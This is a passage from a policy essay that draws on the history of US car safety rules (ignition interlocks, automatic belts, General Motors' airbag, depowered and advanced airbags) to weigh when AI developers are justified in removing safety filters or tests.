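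Automatic belts are a better example than the interlock of a safety feature that deserved to go. They looked like the sensible choice in 1981, when Arnould and Grabowski's *Auto Safety Regulation* found very high benefits relative to costs from replacing manual belts with automatic ones, and much more mixed results for airbags. Carmakers then fitted automatic belts to most of the cars they used to meet the Dole rule. In some, a motor moved the shoulder belt along a track above the door. Among drivers whose motorised belts could not be disconnected, 99 percent wore them in 1987.

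But the motorised systems left the driver to fasten a separate lap belt, and a person who forgot could slide underneath the shoulder belt in a crash. In 1992 NHTSA compared each system with manual belts at the low rate of use of 1983. The best automatic belt reduced deaths by 16 percent, the others by 7 to 10 percent, and airbags with manual belts by 23 percent. Greater use of manual belts alone had meanwhile produced a reduction of about 10 percentage points. NHTSA wrote that the public showed "an almost immediate preference" for airbags, and by the mid-1990s automatic belts had nearly gone.

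The full-power airbag is another example, because weakening a feature counts as dropping it. Early airbags inflated with great force because they had to protect people without seat belts in tests. Starting with the 1998 model year, NHTSA let carmakers reduce that force. Deaths caused by airbags fell from 53 in 1997 to 6 in 2002, partly because more children were riding in the back seat. Most analyses found that the less forceful airbags protected people slightly better than the full-power ones.

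| Feature | When dropped or weakened | Main reason | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors' airbag | After the 1976 models | Poor sales and cost | A later design cut drivers' deaths by 14 percent |
| Ignition interlock | 1974 | Public anger | It had roughly doubled belt use, with a fading effect |
| Continuous buzzer | 1974 | Public anger | It had raised belt use little in private cars |
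| Automatic belts | Early 1990s | Buyers preferred airbags | Most types did no better than ordinary belts |
| Full-power airbag | 1998 models | It killed children and small adults | Fewer deaths from airbags, with no loss of protection |

Two of these five decisions look right, and the loss of the buzzer mattered little. The airbag was probably a mistake, and the interlock may have been. This record is much less alarming than the airbag's alone, but it doesn't obviously justify dropping features freely. Even if only the airbag was a mistake, that is one in five. If wrongly dropping a feature does as much harm each year as wrongly keeping one, a one-in-six chance of a mistake is enough to justify keeping a feature that would take as long to return as the airbag did.

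Five cases from the history of one federal rule cannot establish how often withdrawing a safety feature does harm, and they all concern devices promising enough to reach the road. Winston's *Government Failure* (Brookings, 2006), a general survey of regulation, suggests that many safety requirements achieve less than these did. It cites two studies that found no statistically significant effect of the Consumer Product Safety Commission's rules on the rate of home accidents. If that is typical, most withdrawals would do no harm. But a rule might prevent a few hundred deaths a year without noticeably changing national accident rates.

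### Good reasons to remove an AI safeguard or test

An AI developer may want to remove a safeguard because it blocks legitimate use. Even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose that one in 100,000 requests on some subject comes from a person who means harm, and that a filter stops 99 percent of those and wrongly stops 1 percent of the rest. It will block about 1,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. That may be worth it to prevent help with a nerve agent, but it isn't to prevent a rude poem. The burden also falls unevenly, much as Lomasky complained of airbags, since a filter on biology hinders biologists far more than anyone else.

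The interlock had the same fault. It stopped unbelted drivers from idling the engine or moving the car a few feet, when they faced almost no danger. Making a safeguard like this gentler, as carmakers did with the airbag, is better than removing it. A developer can narrow the filter to the most dangerous requests, or let verified professionals bypass it, and keep most of the protection.

A test that every new model passes, or every new model fails, no longer helps a developer identify which models need more care. If every model can now do the dangerous task, the developer can stop measuring the ability, assume it is there, and keep the protections that go with it. If no model can do the task yet, the test is still useful because one day a model will. Car regulators kept crash testing even after their test proved flawed. In December 1972 a federal appeals court ruled that the crash dummy in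 Standard 208 was too poorly specified to give repeatable results, partly because its neck was too stiff. The following August, NHTSA adopted a better dummy, developed partly by General Motors.

Testing also delays products that help people. Studies reviewed in the Brookings book found that the US drug regulator approved medicines several years later than Britain did, and the book concludes that these delays undoubtedly caused thousands of deaths. It also acknowledges that nobody had measured how many lives the regulator saved by keeping harmful drugs off the market. In 1992 the US responded to the delays by charging drug companies fees and hiring more reviewers. Approvals of new kinds of drug rose from 170 between 1985 and 1992 to 259 between 1993 and 2000. An AI developer whose tests are holding up a release can likewise hire more testers before deciding to run fewer tests.

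Dropping a safeguard is easiest to justify when the developer has checked that its replacement is better. Congress did no such check before it replaced the interlock with the eight-second reminder, and the Phoenix test came two years too late. An AI developer can usually run the old and new filters side by side on the same requests before switching one off.

The hardest reason to assess is that one company's restraint only moves users to another. If a fraction *m* of the people a filter stops go to a rival model that helps them just as well, the filter prevents only 1 − *m* of the harm it otherwise would. People with serious plans have the strongest motive to switch, so *m* may be highest where the potential harm is greatest. The company also loses honest customers who were tired of being refused. This argument is strong when good rivals without the filter are easy to find.

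Every developer can make this argument by pointing to the others. If they all act on it, they all remove the filter, and each can truthfully say that its own filter would have made little difference. The argument also gives no reason to remove a safeguard that rivals have too, or one that prevents accidental harm, since a user who causes harm by accident isn't looking for a way around it. An industry-wide rule would weaken the argument further. Under a passive restraint rule, a buyer who disliked airbags could not have avoided the requirement by buying a Ford instead of a Buick.

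### Are cars and AI too different to compare?

A critic can accept everything said about the airbag and still deny that it is relevant to AI. An airbag that works against a concrete wall this year will work against the same wall in ten years, whereas people actively look for ways around an AI filter and share the ones they find. Car deaths are frequent and governments count them, so NHTSA could eventually measure the airbag's effect on deaths, but nobody can count the attacks that a filter prevented. A car also stays on the road for years, while developers replace AI models so quickly that a safeguard built for one may not suit the next.

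These differences are real, but they don't all favour removing safeguards. Adaptation is a reason to keep updating a filter, and even an outdated one may still stop careless people. Prevented harm is hard to count, which affects both sides, because a year without incidents could mean that the filter worked or that nobody tried anything. Rapid replacement helps the critic most, because it gives a developer frequent chances to restore what it dropped, while a carmaker had to wait for a new model year and a new supplier.

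If cars are too different from AI for the airbag to matter, the critics also lose their best example, because the interlock can't serve as a warning about unpopular AI safeguards either. The interlock may be even less applicable to AI than the airbag. Drivers in 1974 wrote to Congress because they couldn't avoid the interlock by buying another make of new car. A chatbot user who is tired of refusals can switch to a rival, and the developer will see the lost sales before any legislator hears a complaint.

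## Did buyers reject the airbag, or was it poorly sold?

Unlike the ignition interlock, General Motors' airbag was an option that buyers had to order and pay for. The company charged $225 for its Air Cushion Restraint System (ACRS) in the 1974 model year and $315 by 1976. It offered the system on eight large models: the Cadillac DeVille and Eldorado, the Buick Electra, LeSabre and Riviera, and the Oldsmobile 88, 98 and Toronado. Over three model years it sold about 2.2 million of these cars, of which 10,243, or fewer than one in 200, had airbags.

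The company was trying less hard than the usual comparison of sales with capacity suggests. That comparison assumes a capacity of 100,000 airbag cars a year, which puts sales at 3.4 percent of what the company could have made. It had once planned 100,000 airbag cars for 1974 and a million for 1975. Albaum records that in August 1973 the company's president, Edward Cole, cut those plans to 50,000 and 100,000, blaming a late federal rule on crash dummies. By May 1975 the company said it had capacity for only 10,000 more through the 1976 models.

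A 1974 car with airbags did not need an ignition interlock, so a buyer who hated the interlock could avoid it by paying $225 for airbags. That should have helped sales in the airbag's first year, but hardly anyone bought them. Either buyers did not care enough to pay, or nobody had told them about this option.

### What General Motors learned from its customers

At NHTSA's public meeting in May 1975, General Motors presented its own evidence that buyers were indifferent to airbags. It had paid for a telephone survey of 475 people who had bought full-size 1975 Oldsmobiles. Of these, 68 percent had been at least somewhat aware of the airbag option, 11 percent had considered it and 3 percent had bought it. More than half thought airbags would be beneficial if every car had them. But only 1 percent had a great deal of interest in buying one at $300, compared with about a third at $100.

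About 320 people had some idea that the option existed, 50 considered it and 14 bought it. Roughly one in four of those who considered an airbag bought one, but most of the people who had heard of it never seriously considered it. Advertising and salesmen have the most influence between hearing of an option and considering it. The figures do not prove that better selling would have worked, because people who consider an option are already unusually interested in it, and 14 buyers are very few to reason from.

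The answers about price suggest that many buyers thought the airbag too expensive, not that they disliked it. John DeLorean, a former General Motors executive then working for the insurer Allstate, argued that the company's usual cost calculations would have produced a price of about $100. General Motors was losing money on every airbag at three times that price. Both could be true, since DeLorean's figure makes sense only if the company was making airbags in large numbers.

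### What happened in the showroom

In November 1976, after the last ACRS cars had gone on sale, the reporter Albert Karr described in the *Wall Street Journal* how much resistance he had met when he tried to buy one. He had also surveyed buyers, dealers and people who followed the industry, and concluded that "the company and its dealers actively discouraged sales". Many dealers knew little about the airbag and tried to talk interested customers out of it. Cole, who had retired in 1974, thought a carmaker had to create a desire for such an option, and he answered "No" when Karr asked whether the company had done so.

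Cole may have been quick to blame the people who took over, since he had been the airbag's most powerful supporter inside General Motors. But his successor, E. M. Estes, who was then the company's president, admitted on the *Today* show in September 1979 that the company "didn't really push" airbags. IIHS quoted him the next year in *GM and the Airbag: A Decade of Delay*, which accused the company of discouraging interest in the few airbag cars it made. Haddon had already complained that few dealers apparently ever saw the ten-minute film General Motors produced in 1973 to sell them on the airbag.

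People who bought airbags rarely mentioned hostile dealers. When researchers at the University of North Carolina surveyed ACRS owners for General Motors, only 5 of the 475 comments they received were about dealers who had discouraged the purchase, fewer than the number of complaints about the horn. This is weak evidence that dealers did not discourage buyers, though, because the survey went only to owners and so missed anyone a dealer had talked out of buying.

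A 1980 survey for the *New York Times* found that 93 percent of car dealers opposed making airbags compulsory, and a third of those dealers said airbags would hurt sales. Drivers favoured the requirement by 45 percent to 32 percent.

### The study that NHTSA commissioned

NHTSA wanted to know whether a carmaker could do better next time, and whether Karr and IIHS had been fair. It hired National Analysts, a division of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, whose researchers read General Motors' documents and interviewed dealers and consumers. They reported their findings in *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System Marketing* (1983).

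The researchers put much of the blame on dealers. Dealers who liked the airbag from the start tended to sell more cars fitted with it. Some early enthusiasts came to regret stocking the cars, but no early sceptic was won over. But the dealers were interviewed at least six years after the last sale, and those who had been stuck with unsold airbag cars might well remember having doubts from the start even if they had none.

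The researchers put the rest of the blame on fears that General Motors had not dealt with. Buyers worried that the airbag would go off by accident, block their view or cost a lot to replace, but the company presented it as a comfort, a way to avoid wearing a shoulder belt. Buyers who ordered it also could not have a tilting steering wheel, a popular option on expensive cars. An airbag is invisible until it inflates, so the owner had only a dashboard light to show for the money. The researchers recommended making it visible enough to boast about.

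The researchers also questioned the choice of cars. General Motors had put airbags in large cars first, where they added proportionally less to the price, but the researchers thought owners of small cars had more reason to worry about crashes and would have seen the value of airbags sooner. The company would have struggled to start with small cars in 1974, because it had no airbag for them.

Booz Allen Hamilton nevertheless found no lack of commitment at General Motors, which is hard to reconcile with what Estes said. His admission deserves considerable weight because it undermined his own company's argument that the public had rejected airbags. Company documents show what managers planned and paid for more reliably than what they left undone.

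The disagreement is partly about what "commitment" means. General Motors invested heavily in making airbags but showed less commitment to selling them. Its market research was thin and mostly compared airbags with automatic belts, which was not the choice buyers faced, and it never found out what buyers were afraid of. The study reports these failings, but they support Estes more than they support its conclusion about commitment.

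### Why people told pollsters yes and dealers no

General Motors kept asking its customers about airbags after it stopped selling them, and the answers were surprisingly favourable. In 1978, 1,014 owners of its cars in a Midwestern city rated ordinary belts, automatic belts and airbags. Airbags came first on every question about operation, comfort and appearance. In 1979, the company asked 195 owners of large cars in Chicago to choose between a $360 airbag and three kinds of automatic belt costing $80 to $150, and 70 percent chose the airbag. The company gave both surveys to Congressman John Burton and asked him to keep them confidential, but he released them.

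These answers differ from the sales largely because the two groups had different alternatives to the airbag. The Chicago owners had to choose some kind of passive restraint, so they were deciding whether an airbag was worth $210 to $280 more than an automatic belt. A Cadillac buyer in 1975 could keep the car's ordinary belts and pay nothing extra.

| Who answered | Alternative to the airbag | Airbag price | Result |
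|---|---|---|---|
| New car owners at a General Motors clinic, 1971 | Ordinary belts, automatic belts or nothing | $130–160 | 50 percent chose the airbag |
| Buyers of eight large models, 1974–76 | The ordinary belts in the car | $225–315 | Under 0.5 percent bought it |
| Oldsmobile buyers, 1975 | The ordinary belts in the car | $300 | 1 percent had a great deal of interest |
| US drivers, 1978, polled by Peter Hart for NHTSA | Automatic belts | $200 more than the belts | 38 percent chose the airbag |
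| General Motors large-car owners, 1979 | Automatic belts at $80–150 | $360 | 70 percent chose the airbag |
| US drivers, 1983, polled for IIHS | Ordinary belts | $350 | 42 percent chose the airbag |

The alternative cannot explain everything, because 42 percent of drivers in the 1983 poll preferred a $350 airbag to ordinary belts. People can tell a pollster they would pay for something without having to buy it. In 1976 IIHS reported that about 80 percent of people planning to buy a new car preferred protection that required no action from them and would pay $12 a month for it. Over three years that comes to $432, well above what General Motors had been charging for the ACRS. If even a tenth of those people had meant it, the ACRS would have sold far better than it did.

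Opinions were also easy to change, because few people knew much about airbags. In a 1978 poll by Arthur Finkelstein's firm for a group called Consumer Alert, 47 percent at first preferred airbags to ordinary belts. The interviewers then mentioned the $200 price, the $500 bill for replacing an airbag after a crash, and the kinds of crash in which airbags do not help. They did not mention that insurance would usually pay the $500. By the end, only 14 percent still preferred airbags.

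Poll sponsors tended to get answers that suited them. In the same week of November 1983, pollsters for General Motors and for IIHS telephoned Americans about airbags. The General Motors pollsters asked new car buyers whether they wanted a government regulation that would add $320 to the price of their next car, and 35 percent said yes. The IIHS pollsters told drivers that airbags and automatic belts would be much cheaper if every car had them, without saying how much cheaper, and 56 percent said they should be standard.

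The most useful of these surveys may be one that General Motors commissioned in 1976 of owners of its cars with and without airbags. Thirty percent of owners without airbags said they would refuse one in their next car even if it were free, compared with 4 percent of owners who had them. The most common reason owners gave for having an airbag was that the car they wanted already came with one. Many therefore had not chosen their car for the airbag, and living with one seems to have removed most of the fear.

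Low sales of an unfamiliar option are a poor measure of how people will feel about it once they have it. Similarly, if an AI developer leaves a safety setting off by default and few users turn it on, the developer should be cautious about concluding that users don't want it.

### Mercedes, Ford and Chrysler try again

Mercedes-Benz was the next company to offer Americans an airbag. It charged $800 to $900 for one on the driver's side of some 1984 models, according to *Automaker Response to Passive Restraint Regulation* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004), a study of the car industry for California's air pollution regulator. Mercedes put the airbag at the centre of its advertising, which General Motors had not done, and the airbag was selling out by the summer of 1984. Mercedes made it standard on every car it sold in the United States from the 1986 model year. Its customers were rich, and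 many were presumably buying a Mercedes partly for its reputation for safety, so these sales are weak evidence of what other car buyers wanted.

Ford instead offered a driver's airbag on two inexpensive 1986 models, the Ford Tempo and the Mercury Topaz, for $815. Even adjusted for inflation, that was more than General Motors had charged for driver and front-passenger airbags together. Dealers had to order the cars specially and were reluctant to do so. By February 1987 Ford had sold 455 Tempos and 294 Topazes with airbags.

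Ford's chief executive, Donald Petersen, then took charge of the sales effort himself. He wrote to every dealer, and Ford tripled the number of airbag cars it could build, to 36,000 a year. By the start of May the totals had roughly doubled, to 1,014 Tempos and 439 Topazes. That month Ford temporarily cut the price to $295.

Abeles and colleagues report that Ford sold 10,000 to 12,000 of these cars in the option's first year, far more than Albaum's count up to May. If both figures are right, most of the sales came after the price cut. Ford also sold the airbag in packages with air conditioning and an automatic transmission, where it added only about $300 to the price. But the cut came just after Petersen's letters, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the lower price and how much from dealers knowing that the chief executive was watching.

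Helen Petrauskas, the Ford vice-president in charge of safety, thought news stories about drivers who had survived bad crashes had mattered more than either. In a national survey for NHTSA in early 1986, more than 90 percent of people had heard of airbags, but only a third said they would pay as much for one as for a car stereo with a cassette player.

General Motors offered the airbag again in the 1988 model year, as an $850 option on one large Oldsmobile. A rebate cut the price to about $300 for buyers who took the airbag as part of a package. The unofficial view inside the company was that the airbag was too expensive for cheaper cars.

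In May 1988 Chrysler's chief executive, Lee Iacocca, announced that the company would make airbags standard equipment. He had fought them as president of Ford in the 1970s and had attacked them again in his best-selling autobiography. Chrysler's advertisements asked, "Who says you can't teach an old dog new tricks?" A month later Ford said that its 1989 Lincoln Continental would have driver and front-passenger airbags as standard, and that eleven of its lines would have airbags the year after. Buyers of these cars no longer had to ask a reluctant dealer for an airbag, or see its price on a separate line of the bill.

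### What changed between 1976 and 1994

Better selling alone would probably not have saved the airbag in the 1970s. IIHS expected Ford to sell about 350,000 Tempos and Topazes in 1986. If Ford sold a similar number in 1987, the 10,000 to 12,000 with airbags made up about 3 percent, even after a price cut and a personal campaign by the chief executive. At that rate, General Motors would have sold about 66,000 airbags between 1974 and 1976, more than six times as many as it did. Those sales would have produced much better crash data but still used less than a quarter of the company's original capacity.

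Price mattered, but it fell mainly because carmakers had decided to build airbags in large numbers. Engineers who took apart a Ford Tempo's airbag for NHTSA estimated that it would cost the buyer $815 if Ford made 25,000 a year and $258 if it made 350,000. No company was likely to sell 350,000 airbags a year if it sold them only to buyers who asked for them. Chrysler and Ford reached that scale by putting airbags in whole lines of cars.

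Petrauskas preferred publicity as the explanation, and that publicity peaked with the head-on crash at Culpeper in March 1990. Only one of the two drivers had been wearing a seat belt, and Chrysler advertised the crash heavily on television. A month later, IIHS polled car dealers around Washington, D.C., not far from Culpeper. More than half said airbags were the safety feature their customers cared about most. Ten years earlier, nearly all dealers had opposed requiring airbags.

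But the biggest jump in airbag sales came too early for Culpeper to have caused it. At the end of 1988, carmakers and their suppliers told IIHS that they would build 3.3 million cars with driver's airbags in the 1990 model year, up from 480,000 the year before. They fell short, but 27 percent of new cars that year had a driver's airbag. The model year was about half over when the two Chryslers collided. The crash more likely affected later sales, including the spread of passenger airbags, which only 149,000 cars had in 1990. By the 1994 model year, 63 percent of car models had airbags for both the driver and the passenger.

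Favourable stories had also appeared in the 1970s, but they had little effect. In August 1974 Allstate bought newspaper space to describe how Dr James Jonas and his wife had survived a high-speed collision in a Buick with airbags. Jonas liked the airbags so much that he bought another car with them. An interested reader, however, had to find a dealer willing to order one of eight large models during a fuel crisis. By 1990 airbags were available in ordinary Chryslers.

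Car buyers were also becoming more concerned about safety in general. Abeles and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 10 percent of buyers put safety first in the 1980s, compared with about a third in the late 1990s. Different pollsters ran the earlier and later surveys, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Abeles and colleagues think the influence ran both ways, and that airbags in showrooms and advertisements also made people think more about safety.

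By the 1990 model year, regulation had removed the free alternative, which none of the sales campaigns could do. Buyers now had to choose between an airbag and an automatic belt, almost exactly the choice that General Motors had put to the Chicago owners in 1979, and they chose as those owners had. Some may have wanted an airbag mainly because they couldn't stand the belts. Mannering and Winston were right that buyers' willingness to pay spread the airbag, but it did so in a market without the cheapest option.

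The effect of this was clearest among the Japanese carmakers. They had met the rule mostly with automatic belts, and in the 1990 model year only 6 percent of the cars they sold in the United States had airbags, compared with a third of American companies' cars. Two years later, though no law yet required them to change, they had airbags in 54 percent of their cars, a larger share than the American companies had.

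## Was the airbag ready in the 1970s?

By 1990 many car buyers had heard about drivers who walked away from terrible crashes because of an airbag. But when General Motors stopped selling airbags in 1976, the evidence for them still came from laboratories, one test fleet and fewer than a hundred crashes. Engineers had reason to think that airbags worked, but they could not tell from this evidence how well. The evidence also included early signs that a passenger airbag could kill a child.

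### Sleds, baboons and a thousand Chevrolets

In 1970, young Air Force volunteers rode test sleds that stopped abruptly. A lap belt and an airbag together protected them better than a lap belt alone. But Albaum notes that crash tests of four Ford Galaxy models at the University of Michigan soon raised doubts about whether sled tests could predict what happens in a real car. In the spring of 1972, two experimental airbags from the supplier Rocket Research failed in public. One leaked gas through a bad crimp. A faulty solder joint kept the other from inflating at a demonstration for the government's safety advisory council.

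General Motors' 1,000 Chevrolets did better. They covered more than 19 million miles in about a year, and their airbags inflated as intended in nine crashes and by mistake once. The company thought this was too little evidence to show that the system was reliable, but enough to justify offering it to the public in small numbers.

NHTSA expected the public sales to supply the missing evidence. Mela (1974) explained in *NHTSA's Evaluation of Air Cushion Restraint System Effectiveness (ACRS)* that the agency had counted on General Motors selling 150,000 airbag cars over two model years and had predicted about 12,000 crashes by August 1975. Its statisticians planned to sort these crashes by the damage to the car and compare injuries with those in similar cars without airbags. They could not just compare injury totals, because airbag buyers might not be typical drivers. Some people guessed that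 the buyers would be unusually careful, and others that they would be reckless drivers avoiding the ignition interlock.

By May 1974 NHTSA expected no more than 8,000 airbag cars on the road at the end of the year. Mela wrote that this was too few for a statistically significant measure of how much airbags reduced injuries. The team would probably have to settle for matching each person in an airbag crash with about 20 people in similar crashes, to see whether the airbag group fared better or worse. Another paper on the programme, *1974 Accident Experience with Air Cushion Restraint Systems*, reported that crashes in the first year were far rarer than expected.

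### What 89 inflations could prove

Most of the 44 airbag inflations that General Motors reported in May 1975 had happened at low speeds. A month later B. J. Campbell, who directed highway safety research at the University of North Carolina, wrote to Gregory at NHTSA about the 57 inflations known by then. He understood that they had caused more nontrivial injuries than he would expect among people with no restraint, and he wanted more field testing before any rule.

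In April 1976 Gregory reported 89 airbag inflations, with 4 deaths and 20 moderate or severe injuries. One of the dead was an infant who had been lying loose on the front seat and was injured by the driver's hard braking. In two other cases the crash had destroyed the passenger compartment. Six airbags had also gone off when they should not have, three of them in service garages, but Gregory still recommended a rule.

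A few days earlier Charles Kahane, a NHTSA statistician, had compared the four deaths with the agency's latest estimate that airbags would prevent 55 percent of deaths. He concluded that four deaths were too many to explain easily by chance if that estimate was right. NHTSA did not release his analysis for several years. Kahane later told Albaum that he had meant to show that the estimate was too high, not that airbags were useless.

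Four deaths in 89 inflations is a rate of 4.5 percent, with an exact 95 percent confidence interval of 1.2 to 11.1 percent. The chance of four or more deaths would be one in 40 if the true rate were 1.2 percent, as would the chance of four or fewer if it were 11.1 percent.

Judging the airbag also requires the death rate that the same crashes would have produced without it. Mela had projected about 8 deaths in 460 inflations, or 1.7 percent, if the people in the front seats had no protection. An airbag that prevented 55 percent of those deaths would lower the rate to 0.8 percent.

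The interval includes 1.7 percent, so the crashes were consistent with an airbag that did nothing. It also includes much higher rates, which would mean the airbag was killing people. It excludes 0.8 percent, which agrees with Kahane's conclusion. But if the infant is excluded because the braking caused the injuries, three deaths remain and the interval becomes 0.7 to 9.5 percent, which includes 0.8 percent. The only fairly firm conclusion from the field data therefore depended on whether to count the infant's death. The projection of 1.7 percent was also uncertain, since the 89 crashes may have been worse than average.

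General Motors' cars could not have supplied nearly enough crashes to settle the question. If 1.7 percent is right, a study would need about 2,400 inflations to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 40 percent cut in deaths, and about 22,000 to have the same chance of detecting the 14 percent cut that NHTSA eventually measured. The company's cars had produced one inflation for every 250 car-years. At that rate, its fleet of about 11,000 would have taken almost 500 years to produce 22,000 inflations, and the five more years of data that the company asked for would have added only about 220.

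The trial that Coleman arranged in January 1977 was much better suited to testing the claim of a 40 percent cut. According to NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984), Ford agreed to build 140,000 cars with airbags and General Motors 300,000. Once on the road, those cars would have produced about 1,800 inflations a year, enough to test the claim within two years. The manufacturers abandoned the trial that June, when Coleman's successor ordered passive restraints in all cars.

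A NHTSA report of February 1979 found about a third fewer deaths in airbag cars than in cars with belts, but there were too few cases for the difference to be statistically significant. That July the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, objected that the rule rested almost entirely on laboratory tests.

Early figures can be very misleading, even when they favour a device. By the end of 1977, nine people had died in the front seats of Volkswagen Rabbits with automatic belts, which implied a death rate 75 percent lower than in Rabbits with ordinary belts. By 1982, after 254 such deaths, NHTSA estimated that the rate was 19 percent lower.

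### The warning about children

An airbag inflates so fast that it is already full when a person sitting well back reaches it, but it hits someone leaning against the dashboard while it is still bursting out. The obvious worry was small children, who in the 1970s commonly stood on the front seat or sat on its edge.

General Motors had paid for experiments at Wayne State University on the airbag's danger to small children, using baboons in their place. Researchers tied the animals close to the airbag and found that it could seriously injure or kill them. In 1971 the company cited this research as a reason it needed more time. At a conference in May 1972, where the baboon results were presented, General Motors engineers announced what looked like a solution. They had varied the rate of inflation, used a porous fabric and unrolled the cushion from the lower part of the dashboard. Dummies the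 size of three-year-olds, both sitting and standing too close, did well in the tests.

Supporters of the airbag thought the danger was rare. In 1975 IIHS surveyed 4,602 children in vehicles leaving shopping malls in Maryland and Virginia. Only 123, fewer than 3 percent, were positioned where an airbag would hit them soon after it began to inflate. In a related survey, IIHS found that only 7 percent of children were properly restrained.

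The second figure should have caused more concern about the first. A child's position as a car leaves a mall may differ from their position in a crash, because drivers usually brake first. Hard braking throws an unrestrained child forward, so a child who was well back on the seat can be against the dashboard when the airbag goes off. IIHS did consider braking in that year's crash films, which showed dummies lurching forward before a barrier crash and the airbags pushing them back into place, but those dummies represented adults.

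In his June 1976 notice, Coleman listed injury to out-of-position occupants among the possible hazards, and said that laboratory and field experience showed none of them to be significant. The following year, two tests with human cadavers suggested that airbags might cause injuries. Congressman John Dingell of Michigan accused NHTSA of covering up the findings, and Haddon replied that the cadavers' earlier medical conditions might explain them.

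In late September 1979, General Motors announced that it would not offer airbags in any 1980 model because new tests had shown a risk to out-of-position children. Claybrook, then the head of NHTSA, replied within days that the problem was "very narrow" even if General Motors was right about it, and that airbags would save many lives, including those of many children. Her department did not believe that the injuries the company described had ever happened on the road, but she appointed a team of experts to look into them.

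The company's later conduct made its warning easy to dismiss. By mid-November it had told Claybrook that the problem was under control and that it could offer airbags on some 1982 models. The next June it cancelled those airbags as well, this time to save money. Albaum suspects that in this period the company was really worried about lawsuits and the effect of the airbag's price on car sales.

Airbags may already have caused some serious injuries in the 1970s. In *Restraint Performance of the 1973-76 GM Air Cushion Restraint System*, Mertz (1988) reviewed the crashes in which someone in a General Motors car with airbags suffered a serious injury or worse. Many were minor or moderate frontal crashes that left the passenger compartment intact, the kind in which an airbag ought to have worked well. Tests with dummies and animals had shown that such injuries could occur if a person was close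 to the airbag as it inflated, though Mertz could not prove that this was the cause in each case. Mertz estimated that airbags might prevent half of serious injuries in frontal crashes if they could be designed not to badly hurt people who were too close. By this account, that design problem was still unsolved in the 1970s.

### Deaths after airbags became common

The first deaths NHTSA attributes to airbags were of drivers, starting in 1990. The first child died in 1993, and child deaths rose as passenger airbags spread. Deaths among all occupants reached 52 in 1997. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) lists 296 confirmed deaths up to the start of 2009, nearly two-thirds of them children.

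| Who died | Deaths to 1 January 2009 |
|---|---|
| Infants in rear-facing seats | 29 |
| Children in forward-facing child seats | 8 |
| Children unrestrained or improperly restrained | 138 |
| Children wearing lap and shoulder belts | 8 |
| Children killed by the driver's airbag | 8 |
| Adult drivers | 92 |
| Adult passengers | 13 |

These counts come from investigations of individual crashes and grew as investigators confirmed more cases. Albaum gives 6 deaths for 2002, based on a count made in October 2003, but by 2009 the count for that year had risen to 14. He also writes in his conclusions that airbags had killed 41 children by January 2004. That is almost certainly a misprint, because NHTSA lists 166 child deaths before that date and Albaum himself gives 61 by June 1998 elsewhere in the book.

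Of the 138 children without a proper restraint, 115 died in crashes where the driver had braked first. Carmakers had described this case in the 1970s, but the shopping-mall survey had missed it. Infants faced a different danger, because a rear-facing seat puts the baby's head close to the dashboard. The airbag or its cover struck the back of the seat hard enough to fracture the skull. In September 1995 a five-month-old girl in California died this way in a Toyota Camry, although she was correctly strapped in and the crash changed the car's speed by less than 10 mph.

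About a third of the drivers who died were women no taller than 5 feet 2 inches, who tend to sit close to the steering wheel. Most of the drivers were not wearing a seat belt.

The deaths were few compared with the lives saved, but passenger airbags killed more children than they saved. In September 1996 IIHS reported that passenger airbags reduced deaths among front passengers in frontal crashes by 18 percent overall, while deaths among children under ten were 33 percent higher than expected. A month later, NHTSA estimated that passenger airbags raised the risk of death for children under 13 by 13.5 percent. The agency put that number in its report but left it out of the press release. In a paper from about the same time, NHTSA called the situation "a serious dilemma", with 1,664 lives saved so far and 31 crashes in which a passenger airbag had killed a child.

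By the time buyers wanted passenger airbags, carmakers had known about the danger to out-of-position children for 25 years. Ford had earlier cited the problem when it asked for more time to sell cars with an airbag only on the driver's side. No solution was ready when that time ran out, but Albaum found no manufacturer that used the problem as a reason to keep passenger airbags off the market.

### Softer airbags and a family of dummies

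Early airbags were so forceful because a test required them to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man when a car hit a flat barrier at 30 mph. The test did not include dummies the size of a child or a small woman, so a car could pass with an airbag that would have killed a six-year-old.

In March 1997 NHTSA let carmakers replace the barrier crash with a sled test that slowed the dummy over a longer time. This allowed airbags with 20 to 35 percent less force, which most American manufacturers fitted to their 1998 models. The agency feared that some unbelted adults would die as a result. Ricardo Martinez, who ran NHTSA, later said, "we were willing to lose the lives of young adults to save children". He also worried about public opinion, since a device that killed children in minor crashes might not stay compulsory for long.

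Two safety groups, the Center for Auto Safety and a coalition started by parents of children killed by airbags, opposed the change because they expected more deaths among unbelted adults. The extra deaths did not appear in later crash data. The groups and Claybrook, who was by then at Public Citizen, wanted airbags whose force varied with the severity of the crash. General Motors' engineers had tested a similar idea in 1972.

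Around the time of the redesign, parents also moved children to the back seat after a publicity campaign, and more people wore belts. Comparing cars of nearly the same age can separate these effects from that of the redesign. NHTSA counted 0.234 child deaths from passenger airbags per million vehicle-years in 1997 models and 0.065 in 1998 models, a fall of 72 percent. Since families drove both sets of cars in almost the same years, most of that fall probably came from the softer airbags. The rate for 1995 models was 0.539, but those cars were on the road before many parents had heard the warnings.

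NHTSA also allowed people at particular risk to have an airbag on-off switch installed. It approved 57,183 requests but recorded only 11,195 installations, partly because dealers feared lawsuits.

The permanent solution was a May 2000 rule that phased in what NHTSA called advanced airbags over the 2004 to 2007 model years. It added test dummies representing a small woman and children aged one, three and six. A carmaker could pass by showing that the airbag stayed off when a child was in danger, or that it inflated gently enough to do little harm. The rule also lowered the speed of the unbelted barrier test to 25 mph, because an airbag strong enough for 30 mph would have made many of the new requirements impossible to meet. In 2008 NHTSA confirmed one death caused by an airbag.

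### How well airbags worked

Measuring an airbag's effect on deaths requires a comparison group with similar crashes. NHTSA used two in its 1994 study. It compared drivers with front passengers in cars that had an airbag only on the driver's side, and found 8 percent fewer driver deaths in all crashes. It also used the IIHS comparison of frontal crashes with other crashes, and found 12 percent fewer. NHTSA gave the overall result as 10 percent, close to the 11 percent it had found in 1992. Those figures combine belted and unbelted drivers, and about two in three drivers wore belts by then. By 2001 the agency had enough data to estimate the airbag's effect separately for each group.

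| Driver's protection | Cut in deaths assumed in 1984 | Cut in deaths measured by 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag alone | 20–40 percent | 14 percent |
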